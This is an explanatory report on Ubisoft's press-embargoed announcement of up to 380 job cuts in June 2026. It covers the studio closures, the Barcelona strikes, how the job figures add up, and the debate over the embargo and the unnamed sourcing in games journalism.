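# Ubisoft's embargoed announcement of 380 job cuts in June 2026

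## What Ubisoft announced on 10 June 2026, and what a press embargo is

Ubisoft is a French video game publisher listed on the Paris stock exchange. Its best-known series are Assassin's Creed, Far Cry, Just Dance and the Tom Clancy games, which include the shooter Rainbow Six. The founding Guillemot family still runs the company. Ubisoft had 16,590 employees at the end of March 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *Ubisoft pourrait supprimer jusqu'à 380 postes supplémentaires* (2026). Some of its studios lead game projects, while support studios build tools or parts of games for projects led by other studios.

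On Wednesday 10 June 2026 Ubisoft told its staff that it was closing its studios in Winnipeg (Canada) and Belgrade (Serbia), proposing to restructure another in Barcelona, and changing its publishing teams around the world. Up to 380 employees could be affected, a little over 2% of the workforce. Ubisoft (2026) had already announced in a public release in January that it would "selectively close several studios" and continue restructuring, and Palumbo (2026), in *Ubisoft's Sixth Layoff Round of 2026 Claims Winnipeg and Belgrade*, counted five earlier rounds of layoffs that year. In November the company cut 166 more positions in Montreal and Quebec City, according to Gematsu's *Ubisoft lays off 166 staff at Montreal and Quebec studios* (2026).

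Much of the argument in June was about how Ubisoft released the news of the job cuts. It gave the news to several media outlets under a press embargo, and journalists and developers objected that embargoes are for products. A second argument was about AI. Some coverage placed the cuts in a wave of jobs lost to AI, a cause Ubisoft had not given.

### How a press embargo works

A press embargo is an agreement by which a journalist gets information early and promises not to publish it before a set time. Usually, a company's press office emails a journalist to say that it has news coming and asks whether he or she will hold it until, say, 1 PM on Wednesday. If the journalist agrees, the press office sends the material, which might be a press release, some screenshots or a copy of an unreleased game. The journalist writes the story in advance and publishes it at the agreed time.

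Sometimes a signed contract backs an embargo, but often there is only a promise, which people keep because they expect to deal with each other again. A journalist who publishes early can expect the company to leave them out next time, which for a games reporter may mean no advance copies and no interviews. That loss will hurt a small site that depends on reviews more than it will hurt a newspaper.

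A journalist always has to promise to hold the news before knowing exactly what it is, because a press office that described it fully while asking for the promise would already have given it away. This hardly matters with a game, since everyone can guess what sort of thing is on offer, and at worst the journalist gets a dull trailer.

Game companies and game journalists both have reasons to like embargoes. A big game can take dozens of hours to finish. If reviewers could publish whenever they liked, the first review would get most of the readers, so reviewers would have an incentive to stop playing early. A shared publication time removes that incentive. The company gets a burst of coverage on a day it chooses, which can be very close to the release if it expects bad reviews. Embargoes on new games and trailers work in much the same way. According to IBTimes UK's *Ubisoft Announces 380 Job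 Cuts Like a Game Reveal Under Embargo*, outlets get the details in advance so that they can publish as soon as the company makes the news official.

An embargo binds only the people who accept it. A reporter who hears the same facts from an employee has promised the company nothing and can publish at once. So can a reporter who refuses the embargo and then gets the story another way. A journalist who has accepted the embargo is in an awkward position if a rival publishes first. The promise formally still stands, but newsrooms often treat an embargo as over once the news is public.

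Layoff stories seldom involve an embargo. According to Aftermath's *Ubisoft Embargoes Journalists Reporting On Latest Round Of Layoffs*, the main account of the June embargo, reporters usually hear first from someone who has lost a job and then ask the company to confirm it. On 10 June, the news reached reporters both this way and through the embargoed announcement, which makes the order of events somewhat hard to follow.

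### The day in order

Only a few of the day's stories include a time of day, so part of the sequence is inferred. Times are US Eastern unless another zone is given. In June, 1 PM Eastern is noon in Winnipeg, 6 PM in London and 7 PM in Paris, Barcelona and Belgrade.

The earliest sourced event is a meeting in Winnipeg on Wednesday morning, where managers told staff about the closure. Straw learned of it from people inside Ubisoft and reported it in *BREAKING NEWS*, the story that broke the news on the games site Insider Gaming. Soon after he published it, Winnipeg employees began posting on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs.

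His story has no clock time, but it had appeared by 12:07 PM. MobileSyrup's *Ubisoft is shutting down its Winnipeg studio* (2026), which credits Insider Gaming with the first report, carries a correction stamped with that time. The article had said that about 85 staff were affected, and Ubisoft Canada had since confirmed that the number was about 65. (Straw's story received the same correction.) It was 11:07 AM in Winnipeg, which fits a morning meeting. Ubisoft Canada had therefore confirmed part of the news to MobileSyrup almost an hour before the embargo on the full announcement ended.

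It is less clear whether Les Echos, the French business daily, published before or after 1 PM. Palumbo, writing for the games and hardware site Wccftech, credits it with revealing both closures and the figure of up to 380, but his article gives no clock time. Les Echos may have had its own sources. PC Gamer's *Ubisoft closes another 2 studios, lays off hundreds more employees* attributes the 380 figure to an unnamed source and cites Les Echos for a claim that further cuts were coming in Ubisoft's American operations. If Les Echos knew things that the other outlets did not, it probably was not relying only on Ubisoft's press office.

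At some point before 1 PM, Ubisoft also contacted other outlets itself. Straw was the first to claim publicly that several well-known outlets had received the information under embargo, and reporters at multiple outlets then confirmed this to Aftermath. They said Ubisoft had approached them fairly close to the release time. Some had agreed to the embargo before they knew the subject, because Ubisoft had said only that it would announce something soon. In at least one case, Ubisoft explained that staff in Belgrade were still hearing the news. Aftermath sent Ubisoft questions but had received no reply when it published.

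What is known about the embargo therefore comes from journalists, most of them unnamed, and not from Ubisoft. Several people at different outlets told Aftermath the same thing, which is decent evidence that the embargo existed and of the hour it was set for. The evidence is weaker on how many outlets accepted it and on the exact wording of Ubisoft's request.

It is also unclear whether Ubisoft approached reporters before or after Straw's story appeared, which affects how much they could have guessed when they agreed to the embargo blind. A games reporter who had already read that Ubisoft was closing Winnipeg could have made a fair guess at what "something soon" was. One who got the email earlier in the day, shortly after a season of game announcements, might well have expected a game.

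The embargo lifted at 1 PM Eastern, 6 PM British time, about an hour and a half after the Paris exchange closed. Kotaku's *Ubisoft Faces New Studio Closures And Mass Layoffs* (2026) went online at 1:08 PM, according to the page's metadata. It reported both studio closures, the Barcelona restructuring, the publishing cuts and the total of up to 380 job cuts. VGC's *Ubisoft is closing multiple studios, resulting in up to 380 job losses* and The Game Business' *Ubisoft to close Winnipeg and Belgrade studios. 380 roles at risk* report the same core facts but show no publication time. The Game Business' article was online by 2:37 PM, when Engadget published *Ubisoft reportedly shuts down more studios and lays off staff*, which credits it.

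Kotaku cited "a source familiar with the ongoing restructuring" and PC Gamer "a source familiar with the matter". VGC wrote that it "understands" the facts to be true, and The Game Business named no source. None of the four said whether it had accepted an embargo. Their wording is equally consistent with an anonymous briefing from the press office and an ordinary leak. Eight minutes is quick for Kotaku's article, but a practised news writer can write a few paragraphs in that time.

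One statement shows that "a source" could be the company itself. Lefebvre (2026), in *Ubisoft closing Winnipeg studio, impacting 65 employees*, a CTV News story stamped 4:51 PM on the day of the announcement, quotes an emailed statement from Ubisoft spokesperson Caroline Stelmach that the company was "continuing to take targeted actions to reduce costs". Two days later, BetaKit's *Ubisoft closes Winnipeg office, laying off another 65 staff* repeated Stelmach's sentence word for word but attributed it to "a source from within Ubisoft". Whether the company requested that attribution or BetaKit chose it, an official statement was presented as inside information, so readers of that week's coverage can't tell a leak from a briefing by the label alone.

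More of the reported details were confirmed during the afternoon. MobileSyrup added Belgrade at 3:29 PM. According to *Ubisoft shuts down Winnipeg studio* (Sinclair, 2026), Stelmach told the Canadian business site The Logic that the layoffs affected no other studio in Canada. Wccftech had written that Montreal was losing people too, and Ubisoft contacted the site to say that there were no "production layoffs" there. Straw had reported that morning that about 170 people were being taken off Rainbow Six projects and an unannounced project, but his sources told him that these were not additional layoffs at that point. Later reports may have confused these changes with layoffs.

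Insider Gaming broke the Winnipeg story. MobileSyrup, Kotaku, Aftermath and BetaKit all credit it, and the 12:07 correction puts its report before the embargo lifted. It is less clear who first reported Belgrade or the figure of 380, which may have come from Les Echos or from one of the outlets that published around 1 PM.

Managers in Winnipeg had told staff about the layoffs that morning, so IBTimes UK's claim that Ubisoft confirmed them "to the press first" is wrong for Winnipeg. The claim may be partly right for Belgrade. If the explanation Ubisoft gave reporters was true, some journalists knew about the closure before some of the people who worked there.

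### The internal message

Ubisoft also posted a message to all staff on its internal communications channel. Henderson published the text on Insider Gaming in *Ubisoft Announces Approximately 380 Employees Could be Impacted by Restructuring Changes*. The message is the closest thing to an official account of the whole round of cuts. The time it was posted is unknown, but it mentions announcements Ubisoft had already made "today", so it probably went up after the Winnipeg meeting. It was public by the time Game Informer published *Ubisoft Announces More Studio Closures And Layoffs Amid New Organizational Restructuring* (Stewart, 2026), which credits Insider Gaming for the message and is stamped 5:51 PM, with no time zone. It is not known whether most employees could read the message before 1 PM Eastern.

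To explain the decisions, Ubisoft wrote that it had spent the past months simplifying how it operates, reducing its cost base and strengthening the company for the long term. It added that they also reflected a lower level of activity after reviews of its portfolio, the set of games it has in production. It did not mention AI. The message then presents the closures of Winnipeg and Belgrade as decisions already taken. For Barcelona, it describes a "proposed restructuring", subject to consultation with employee representatives, under which the studio would shift to Rainbow Six. It says changes in publishing are "underway", but gives no detail about where or how many.

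The announcement then gives the number of jobs: "Pending consultations, these decisions mean that up to 380 employees could be impacted." "Up to" makes 380 the maximum. "Could be impacted" does not say that anyone will lose a job, although for the people in Winnipeg that was no longer in doubt. "Pending consultations" refers to the talks that many countries legally require between an employer and workers' representatives before a collective redundancy (the dismissal of many workers for business reasons) becomes final. Until those talks end, the jobs are roles at risk, meaning that the employer has proposed cutting them but has not yet done so.

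Some of the 380 jobs are therefore already gone and others might still be saved, but Ubisoft did not give staff a breakdown by site that would let them separate the two. Insider Gaming supplied site figures from its own reporting.

Some reports left out that the 380 job cuts were not yet final. The Game Business described 380 jobs as "at risk", and Aftermath wrote that 380 jobs were lost but added that this was pending consultation. IBTimes UK reported "380 total job losses" without any such qualification. Eurofound, the EU agency whose database tracks large restructurings, dates the announcement to 10 June and describes Ubisoft as cutting 380 jobs. Its entry also gives a larger total of 502, which appears to include later cuts.

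Ubisoft held at least one staff meeting, posted the internal message, answered some reporters by email and briefed others under embargo, but it staged no public reveal. The day's coverage cites no press release or event. Shortly before, as Stewart noted, the company had presented Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced and Rayman Legends Retold at the Summer Game Fest showcase. Critics compared the layoffs to a game reveal. IBTimes UK did so in a headline, and Aftermath made the milder point that embargoes of this kind normally go with reviews and product announcements. Like the game reveal, the layoff announcement had a set time, and chosen outlets were told in advance.

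## Which jobs were cut, and what happened to the workers

About 309 of the 380 jobs were in Winnipeg, Belgrade, Barcelona and San Francisco, according to company statements, local reports and one official US filing. The rest were probably in publishing offices that Ubisoft did not name.

### Winnipeg and Belgrade

The Winnipeg studio opened in January 2019 and had about 65 staff when it closed. It was a support studio, and much of its work was on technology that players never see. According to The Game Business, it worked on Anvil and Snowdrop, the engines (the software a game runs on) behind many Ubisoft titles. It also helped with Rainbow Six Siege, Far Cry 6 and Assassin's Creed Valhalla. Palumbo adds Star Wars Outlaws to that list and mentions that a Winnipeg programmer gave a conference talk about how that game's vehicles use machine learning.

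In 2022, Ubisoft said it would invest $139 million in its Winnipeg studio by 2030 and triple the studio's workforce, as Lefebvre recalled on the day of the closure.

The Belgrade studio was the older and larger of the two. It started in 2016 with ten employees and grew to 100, all of whom were dismissed, according to *Ubisoft shuts down studio in Belgrade* (2026), a report in the Serbian weekly Vreme. The studio had worked on two Ghost Recon games, The Crew 2, Skull and Bones and Assassin's Creed Shadows. It had also worked on Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced, a remake that Ubisoft released on 9 July, a month after announcing the closure.

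In late July, Ubisoft cited both closures to investors among the signs that its transformation plan was moving forward, according to Marchandon's Reuters report of 23 July, *Ubisoft maintains outlook, says some major titles delayed to 2028, 2029*.

The coverage does not include the severance terms in Winnipeg and Belgrade, and neither MobileSyrup nor Vreme quotes a union or a government on the closures. But when Ubisoft closed its Halifax studio in January, the Nova Scotia premier's office said it was "deeply concerned" for the 71 people who lost their jobs, according to Global News' *‘Nobody saw it coming’*. The office also disclosed that Ubisoft had earned about $12.6 million through a provincial tax credit since 2017.

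### Barcelona, San Francisco and the missing 71

Ubisoft proposed to move its Barcelona studio, which had also worked on The Division and Assassin's Creed, entirely to Rainbow Six. The change put up to 51 people at risk, or 28% of the staff, according to Insider Gaming's *Ubisoft Barcelona to Strike Following Latest Restructuring Which Will Layoff 51 Developers*, which implies a studio of about 180 people. Vreme cites local sources who put the number at risk at more than 60, but Ubisoft later used 51. The proposal did not include a second Ubisoft studio in the city that makes mobile games.

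The first reports gave no exact number for San Francisco. Game Informer (2026) repeated Insider Gaming's description of "dozens" of people. But on the same day, Ubisoft filed a WARN notice, the advance warning of a mass layoff that US law requires from larger employers. The notice, reproduced in LayoffTracker's *Ubisoft* (2026), covers 93 people at an office on Mission Street, with the layoffs taking effect on 10 August.

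The workers cut in San Francisco probably didn't mainly make games. MobileSyrup lists San Francisco among the studios Ubisoft had closed before June, so the remaining office was probably mostly a publishing one. WN Hub's *Ubisoft to lay off several hundred employees and close two studios* says the cuts there affected marketers, engineers and other specialists, which roughly fits.

The four sites add up as follows:

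65 (Winnipeg) + 100 (Belgrade) + 51 (Barcelona) + 93 (San Francisco) = 309

That leaves up to 71 of the 380 job cuts for other offices, if the figures are comparable. They may not be fully comparable, because the first two are rounded and Ubisoft may have counted people differently for its own total than for a US filing. Still, the remainder is about what one would expect, because the restructuring also covered publishing teams around the world.

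Eurofound's *Ubisoft, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) lists 100 job cuts in the United States, at "the San Francisco site and others". If 93 of those were in San Francisco, about seven were elsewhere in the country, and some 64 of the 380 were at unidentified sites outside the United States. The 100 looks rounded, though, so the figure of seven is only a rough estimate.

### The Montreal staff who changed projects

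According to Outlook Respawn (2026), Ubisoft took about 170 people in Montreal off their projects in June, roughly 120 from Rainbow Six Siege and another 50 from its mobile version. They were to move to other work inside the company.

Some reports described this as job losses. Tech4Gamers' *Ubisoft Lays Off Even More Employees, Shutters Winnipeg Studio* wrote that the 120 and the 50 had "also lost their positions", and added them to an early figure of 85 for Winnipeg, which Ubisoft had since corrected. This cannot be right, because adding 170 to the 309 jobs at the four sites gives 479, well above Ubisoft's stated maximum of 380.

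After Palumbo reported layoffs in Montreal, Ubisoft denied only "production layoffs", meaning cuts among the people who make the games. It also told Sinclair that no other Canadian studio was affected, but a publishing team is not a studio. Both statements could therefore be true even if Ubisoft cut a few publishing staff in Montreal. There is no direct evidence of such cuts, but they could be part of the missing 71.

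### Why Eurofound says 502

In October, Ubisoft announced that it would close RedLynx, its studio in Finland, with the loss of about 52 jobs, and lay off 70 people in Singapore. Eurofound added these cuts to the June figure in an update of 14 October instead of opening a new record, so the record lists a total of 502 (380 + 52 + 70) although its text gives 380.

Ubisoft did not announce 502 job cuts on 10 June, although the record still carries that date. The figure is also not the total for the year, because Eurofound keeps a separate 2026 record for Ubisoft in France and the sum leaves out several rounds of cuts from before June.

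Ubisoft announced or proposed the following cuts in 2026, up to November. The figures for Sweden, Abu Dhabi and Red Storm are from Palumbo's list.

- Halifax, Canada (January): studio closed, 71 jobs
- Paris headquarters (from January): up to 200 voluntary departures
- Sweden: about 55 jobs
- Abu Dhabi: 29 jobs
- Toronto (February): 40 jobs, according to Insider Gaming's *Ubisoft Toronto Lays Off 40 Employees* (2026)
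- Red Storm, United States: 105 jobs
- Winnipeg, Belgrade, Barcelona, San Francisco and publishing (June): up to 380 jobs
- RedLynx, Finland (October): studio to close, about 52 jobs
- Singapore (October): 70 jobs
- Montreal and Quebec City (November): 166 jobs

The listed cuts total 1,168 jobs, about a third of them from the June round. Fewer people than that were dismissed, because the list counts proposals at their maximum size and the Paris departures were meant to be voluntary.

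The Paris headquarters is also why counts of the rounds differ. Palumbo, who counted five rounds before June, seems to have left it out because Ubisoft was not planning ordinary layoffs there. The company had instead opened talks on a *rupture conventionnelle collective*, a French scheme in which an employer and unions agree on terms for people who choose to leave, subject to the authorities' approval. A spokesperson said it "could involve up to 200 positions", according to TechRadar. Ubisoft (2026) was more direct in its 12 February sales release for investors, which gave an "objective to reduce headcount" at the headquarters by 200.

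The Halifax closure was the most contested of the earlier cuts. Workers there had voted to unionize shortly before Ubisoft shut the studio. The company said the closure was unrelated to the vote, and the workers reached a settlement with it a few months later, according to MobileSyrup.

### The strikes in Barcelona

Workers in Barcelona went on strike while the cuts were still under consultation and open to negotiation.

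According to Insider Gaming, workers planned to stop work on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons from 30 June to 16 July, six times in all. The dates would have been 30 June and 2, 7, 9, 14 and 16 July. WN Hub's *Employees at Ubisoft Barcelona have initiated a strike* gives 17 July as the end date, but that was a Friday.

A more puzzling difference is that VGC's *Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced studio Ubisoft Barcelona strikes* describes a three-day strike that had just begun. VGC published the story after the game came out on 9 July. On 14 July the Catalan branch of the CGT, a Spanish union confederation, posted that the studio was going on strike. *Ubisoft Barcelona Strike* (Понікарчик, 2026) reproduces the post. The workers may have replaced their last two afternoons of striking with three days in a row, from 14 to 16 July, or someone may have confused three weeks with three days, but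 the reports don't show which.

The strikers wanted Ubisoft to withdraw the 51 layoffs, negotiate a new "mandate" (which seems to mean a new project for the team), and guarantee no further mass layoffs for at least five years. They also wanted to go back to working remotely up to 60% of the time and to get the promotions and pay rises they said Ubisoft had promised, though these two demands had little to do with the restructuring.

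Much of the anger was about Black Flag Resynced, which sold two million copies on its first day. The Barcelona team "did all the underwater levels", one of its animators wrote on X. Ubisoft had announced the layoffs on 10 June, a month before the game came out, but several outlets wrote as if it had fired the people who made the game after it became a hit. Windows Central's *Ubisoft rewards its Barcelona branch* (2026), for example, wrongly says that the layoffs "were announced shortly after" the successful launch.

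Ubisoft normally gives a team its next project well before the current one is finished, sometimes a year ahead, according to Insider Gaming's *Ubisoft Barcelona Celebrates Successful Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced Launch With Layoffs*. The Barcelona team raised its lack of a new assignment as early as summer 2025 but never got one, and some workers concluded that the layoffs were coming however well *Black Flag Resynced* did. Their account is anonymous and comes from one side, but it agrees with Ubisoft's that the company had no more Assassin's Creed work planned for the studio. If so, strong sales in July were unlikely to change much.

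It is unclear how many of the 51 lost their jobs or what severance the talks produced. About a month after the announcement, WN Hub's *Media*, relying on Insider Gaming, reported that all 51 had already left. But after the strike had started, Ubisoft told VGC that the cuts were still a proposal and that it would make no final decision until the consultation was over. In the same article, the union said that the 51 "will lose their jobs in the coming weeks". The company and the union disagreed about nearly everything else, but both described the job losses as still to come, so the report that the 51 had already left was probably premature. Eurofound's record, last updated in October, still gives the original plan of about 50.

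This strike is separate from a later one at Ubisoft Mobile Barcelona, a mobile games studio in the same city. On 1 September about 40 people gathered outside that studio to protest against the end of remote work there. The CGT said nearly half the workforce supported the strike, according to Catalan News' *Nearly half of Ubisoft staff supports first day of strike* (2026).

### The November cuts and the fall in headcount

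When Ubisoft cut 166 positions in Montreal and Quebec City on 19 November, it gave the press a statement on the record. According to Gematsu, a spokesperson said that production needs were changing "as our portfolio evolves" and that the company had to adjust the size of some teams. Ubisoft also said the workers would get severance, extended health benefits and help finding a new job, but it did not say how much the severance would be.

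The number of people laid off, 166, is close to the 170 in Montreal who had changed projects in June, and some may well be the same people. A source told IGN, whose report Gematsu cites, that the cuts covered people whose projects Ubisoft had cancelled or refocused, and others it could not reassign because it had fewer active projects. That could include a developer who left Rainbow Six in June and was still waiting for a new project in November. But the 166 also included people in Quebec City, and nobody has published a list of their former projects, so the similar totals could be a coincidence.

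Ubisoft published its half-year results the same day. They showed a net loss of €254.5 million, although the company said Black Flag Resynced had "outperformed expectations" (Gamereactor, *Black Flag Resynced beat Ubisoft's expectations, and 166 people were laid off*, 2026).

The results also showed that Ubisoft's workforce fell by about 1,100 (6.6%) between April and September, from 16,590 to about 15,500, according to Kleffmann (2026) in *Ubisoft Merges Two Creative Houses, Establishes an AI Department*. Eurofound puts the reduction over the past four years at 20%.

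The fall of 1,100 in headcount is the number of people who left, for any reason, minus the number who joined, so it is not a count of layoffs. Even if all 380 people in the June round had left by the end of September, they would account for only about a third of the fall. Some of the others had probably lost their jobs in earlier rounds but were still on the payroll in March, and some may have taken the voluntary terms in Paris. The rest would be people who resigned or retired and were not replaced. Ubisoft has not said how large each group was.

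The 166 jobs in Canada are in addition to the 1,100. A French newswire story that gars d1 (2026) copied to a stock market forum in *Ubisoft accuse de lourdes pertes au 1er semestre, mais promet du mieux* presents these cuts as a continuation of the same reduction. The cuts at RedLynx and in Singapore also came too late to be included in the 1,100, since Ubisoft announced them in October.

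## The case against the embargo

The embargo's named critics were mostly journalists. Nathan Grayson reported in Aftermath that some developers and members of the press thought the outlets that agreed to it "were effectively doing Ubisoft's job for it". Tom Henderson, the co-founder and editor-in-chief of Insider Gaming, wrote about the dispute on X, according to TweakTown's *Ubisoft is closing two studios*. 80 Level's *Ubisoft Closes 2 Studios & Lays Off Around 380 Employees* quoted Henderson at length and added harsher criticism of its own.

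The size of the outcry is unclear. Grayson wrote only of "a stir on social media". IBTimes UK described a "massive backlash" with critics from beyond the games world, but it named none of these critics and quoted only one member of the public, a Reddit user. Some of the anger it described, such as calls for Ubisoft to close altogether, was not really about the embargo. The insult in IBTimes UK's headline came from Grayson. Neither outlet counted the posts or named a developer who objected. Straw quoted LinkedIn posts by Winnipeg employees, who wrote about losing their jobs and didn't mention the embargo.

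IBTimes UK also wrongly called Henderson "Aftermath's Tom Henderson". The mistake makes criticism from two outlets look like criticism from one, and it hides that Henderson was defending his own site's decision to publish.

The dispute reached people outside the English-language games press. PlayGround.ru's *СМИ* ("Media") told Russian players that Ubisoft had tried to set an embargo on news of mass layoffs, and an opinion newsletter ran Clownfish TV's *Ubisoft closes two studios and tried to silence the layoff news*. These articles don't show how many of those people cared.

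### Control over the timing

An embargo lets a company schedule coverage of its own bad news. The Reddit user thought Ubisoft wanted "to control the flow of information to their liking" after a year of layoff stories. Jack Shafer, who covered the media for Reuters, had made the same complaint about embargoes in general. In a live chat quoted by Talking Biz News, he said that companies give "self-serving reasons" for them, such as allowing writers time to think, when they actually want "maximum impact".

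A company presumably wants news of layoffs to have as little impact as possible, and a shared publication time could help with that too. If every outlet publishes the same few facts at 1 PM, readers see one story instead of news of another closure every hour. Reporters who already have the company's version may also feel less need to look for another. If that was Ubisoft's plan, it failed, because Insider Gaming ran separate stories that day on Winnipeg, Belgrade and San Francisco, all from its own sources.

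In the reporters' defence, Ubisoft could have timed the news just as well without them by issuing a press release at 1 PM. Talking Biz News points out that embargoes can make a story look more newsworthy than it is, because everyone reports it at once, so they are poorly suited to burying layoffs. The reporters gave up the freedom to publish between Ubisoft's approach and 1 PM. That gap was fairly short, though nobody has published its exact length.

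The short gap also weakens the usual defence of embargoes, that they give journalists time to do the work properly. A reviewer may have a game for a week, but a reporter who heard about two studio closures shortly before the deadline had little time to find an employee in Belgrade or ring a union in Barcelona. The embargo probably did readers little harm, but it didn't give them better stories.

80 Level called the embargo "an attempt to silence outlets in the future", which is a guess about Ubisoft's motives. Ubisoft told Insider Gaming that the information was under embargo after the site had published some of its stories, but Henderson's statement mentions no threat or request to take anything down. Research described by the European Journalism Observatory found that sources rarely punish journalists for breaking an embargo, and that journalists keep their promises anyway because they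 dislike cheating. Games reporters may feel more pressure because they depend more on the companies they cover.

### Warning the workers

Grayson's main concern was the people losing their jobs. He wrote that companies often lay people off callously and leave them little time to prepare emotionally or financially. He therefore believed workers deserve "all the advance notice they can get", no matter who gives it to them. He thought journalists who held the news were helping the company, especially once some employees knew and were talking about it in public. Some employees in Winnipeg were already doing so by late morning.

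This principle is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how a reporter could have acted on it on 10 June. The people in Winnipeg already knew. Someone in Belgrade might have read about the closure a little before a manager announced it, but not early enough to save money or find another job. In Barcelona the cuts were still a proposal, with weeks of talks to come.

The publishing staff had the most to gain from an early story, because Ubisoft said the least about them. But if the embargoed briefing contained roughly what outlets published around 1 PM, it did not list the publishing offices. A marketing employee reading an early story would have learned only that cuts were coming somewhere in the division. Grayson conceded that early reports can cause "panic and uncertainty" while journalists are still piecing the facts together.

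His argument is therefore stronger against the notice Ubisoft gave its workers than against the reporters who accepted the embargo. An outlet that learned of a closure weeks ahead and kept quiet at the company's request would be much harder to defend, but there is no sign that any outlet did this.

### Protecting the company

Henderson's best-known line is that "it has NEVER been the media's job to protect a company". The rest of his statement, published by 80 Level, is less absolute. He called the embargo "weird but understandable", because employers should tell their staff first. He also said that Ubisoft had told the affected teams before his site, Insider Gaming, published each story, and that this was how the site found out. He accepted that a few affected people probably hadn't heard. According to IBTimes UK, he was glad that his site had done what it was supposed to do, but not glad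 to have published articles about layoffs.

80 Level's writer rejected even "understandable", and thought that pushing for a layoff embargo had made things worse for Ubisoft's reputation.

Henderson had an interest in the matter. Insider Gaming never received the embargo and got the Winnipeg story first, so a rule against layoff embargoes would not hurt it. That doesn't make him wrong, but reporters at other sites had no story until Ubisoft called them.

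A short delay also probably does little to protect a company. The articles published from around 1 PM were unfavorable to Ubisoft, whether or not their writers had accepted the embargo. Kotaku called the company's 2026 release schedule "exceptionally thin" and mentioned employees who had called for new leadership. PC Gamer contrasted the founding family's struggle to keep control of the company with the hundreds, "and probably thousands", of ordinary employees losing their jobs.

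Grayson's argument, which is the more convincing one, is about habit. He asked why some reporters' first instinct was to accept "a random embargo", and whether a system built around products, reviews and release dates makes it harder to investigate when necessary. The European Journalism Observatory's article gives him some support by noting that sources seem to gain more from embargoes than journalists do. A reporter who accepts every embargo because most are about trailers will eventually accept one on more serious news, such as job cuts.

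### Promising before knowing

Reporters promised to hold "something" and then learned that it was about layoffs. Grayson wrote that they might have agreed less readily, or not at all, if they had known more.

The objection is that reporters who agree to an embargo like this have not given informed consent. Reporters always accept an embargo before they know the full story, but a press office can usually tell them what kind of news to expect. Ubisoft could have described it as "an announcement about our organisation", which would have revealed very little while letting games reporters know that it wasn't a trailer. The company has not explained why it was so vague.

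Journalism codes are clearer about when an agreement must be made than about how much each side must know. Under NYU Journalism's student handbook, terms for how a reporter may use information, such as "off the record" and "on background", "must be agreed to beforehand, never after". The passage does not discuss embargoes, but the same logic applies to them. Ubisoft could not bind Insider Gaming by announcing an embargo after the stories were published. By TweakTown's account, Ubisoft's message to Insider Gaming also confirmed that the layoffs were planned.

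It is harder to fault the reporters who agreed to the embargo without knowing what it covered. They made their promise before they got the information, so the deal meets the handbook's test. But Reuters' *Standards & Values* also tells journalists to make sure the ground rules with a source are clear, and a deal to hold an unspecified announcement is not very clear. A reporter could have asked what sort of announcement it was and turned down the embargo if Ubisoft wouldn't answer.

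Once the reporters knew about the cuts, their options were poor. They could break their promise, tell Ubisoft they were withdrawing from it and publish a little early, or wait. Publishing early looked even worse to any reporter who knew that staff in Belgrade were still hearing the news. With so little time left, waiting was reasonable, and if the reporters made a mistake, they made it earlier. It is not known how many reporters were in this position. Aftermath wrote only of "some", and none of them gave a name.

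### Stories that credited unnamed sources

Henderson thought it was dangerous for the industry to follow layoff embargoes, and more dangerous to publish the news "like we learned info from sources rather than the company itself". The second is a serious charge because it involves misleading readers, not just making them wait.

The American news agency AP requires "as specific as possible a description of the source" and, when it is relevant, the source's motive. Reuters tells its journalists never to mislead deliberately in their sourcing, and never to write "sources" when they have only one. It prefers named sources because they are responsible for the information they provide, and an older edition of its handbook, Reuters (2015), calls anonymous sources "the weakest sources". These rules don't bind games sites, but they are a fair standard for judging the June stories.

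Kotaku cited "a source familiar with the ongoing restructuring" and PC Gamer "a source familiar with the matter." Both phrases are singular, so they don't inflate the number of sources. Whether they are specific enough depends on who the source was. They are fair if the source was an employee who could be fired for talking, since a reporter could safely say little more. They are misleading if the source was a press officer, because "a company representative" would have been more exact and put nobody at risk, and Ubisoft's wish to have the news out at a set hour would have been a relevant motive.

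VGC wrote that it "understands" the facts, and so did IGN, judging by Sameteem's forum copy of its story, *Ubisoft Closing 2 More Studios Amid Further Cuts and Job Losses*. That wording doesn't describe a source. The Game Business stated the cuts as fact. All three reports fall short of AP's standard, wherever the information came from.

Other evidence in the articles is mixed. VGC and IGN both refer to "organizational changes within" Ubisoft's global publishing arm, a phrase that is not in the internal message Henderson published. Both may have taken it from a press office text, or one writer may have read the other, but the phrase is common enough that the match could be a coincidence. On the other hand, Kotaku and VGC both put the Winnipeg studio at roughly 100 employees, although Ubisoft Canada had already confirmed about 65 to MobileSyrup (2026). If the press office briefed either site,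 it apparently didn't give a headcount for the studio. None of this shows that a particular outlet accepted the embargo.

Insider Gaming's own story raises the same question. Straw quoted "an Ubisoft source" as saying that Rainbow Six Siege "remains a strong brand" and that it is "normal practice to adjust team size and resource allocation". PocketGamer.biz's *Ubisoft closes Winnipeg and Belgrade studios as up to 380 roles impacted* then attributed the gist to "a Ubisoft source". The quotation reads like a prepared statement, since few employees talk like that to a reporter on the day a studio closes. But in his other story that day, *Ubisoft Closes Belgrade Studio, 100 Employees Let Go*, Straw wrote that Ubisoft had not responded to multiple requests for comment. The quotation may have come from a manager, or from a document written for staff. If it came from the press office, Insider Gaming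 also hid a source, which is the practice its editor complained about.

The only well-documented case of the practice Henderson described came two days later, when BetaKit attributed an official statement to an inside source. It had nothing to do with the 1 PM embargo, but it shows that the practice does happen.

Unclear sourcing can mislead readers by making one briefing look like several independent discoveries. TheSixthAxis' *Report* (2026) credited Insider Gaming with the story and described VGC and Game Developer, a trade site, as "adding weight to it". If those two sites got their information from Ubisoft, they were passing on the company's confirmation, which is stronger evidence than another leak, but readers couldn't tell. By the evening of 11 June, the Serbian weekly Vreme was citing "several industry sources". It may well have had several, since it had its own local contacts, or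 it may have been counting other outlets' articles.

Vague sourcing can also make solid news look doubtful. A day after the announcement, GamingBolt still labelled its article *Ubisoft’s Restructuring Might Affect Around 380 Employees* a rumor, although Ubisoft had already told its entire staff. When a figure comes from "a source", nobody at the company has to answer for it later, which matters for a number as imprecise as "up to 380".

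In the reporters' defence, Ubisoft may have made anonymity a condition. A journalist's promise not to name a source can be legally binding. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop a source from suing newspapers that promised him confidentiality and then named him. A reporter with little time before the deadline was also in a weak position to negotiate better terms. However, it is not known whether Ubisoft set this condition, and its staff were willing to be identified elsewhere that day. MobileSyrup, Sinclair and Palumbo all openly attributed information to the company, and PC Gamer named the Ubisoft Paris programmer whose LinkedIn post it cited on the Barcelona cuts.

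### Whether a layoff embargo was new

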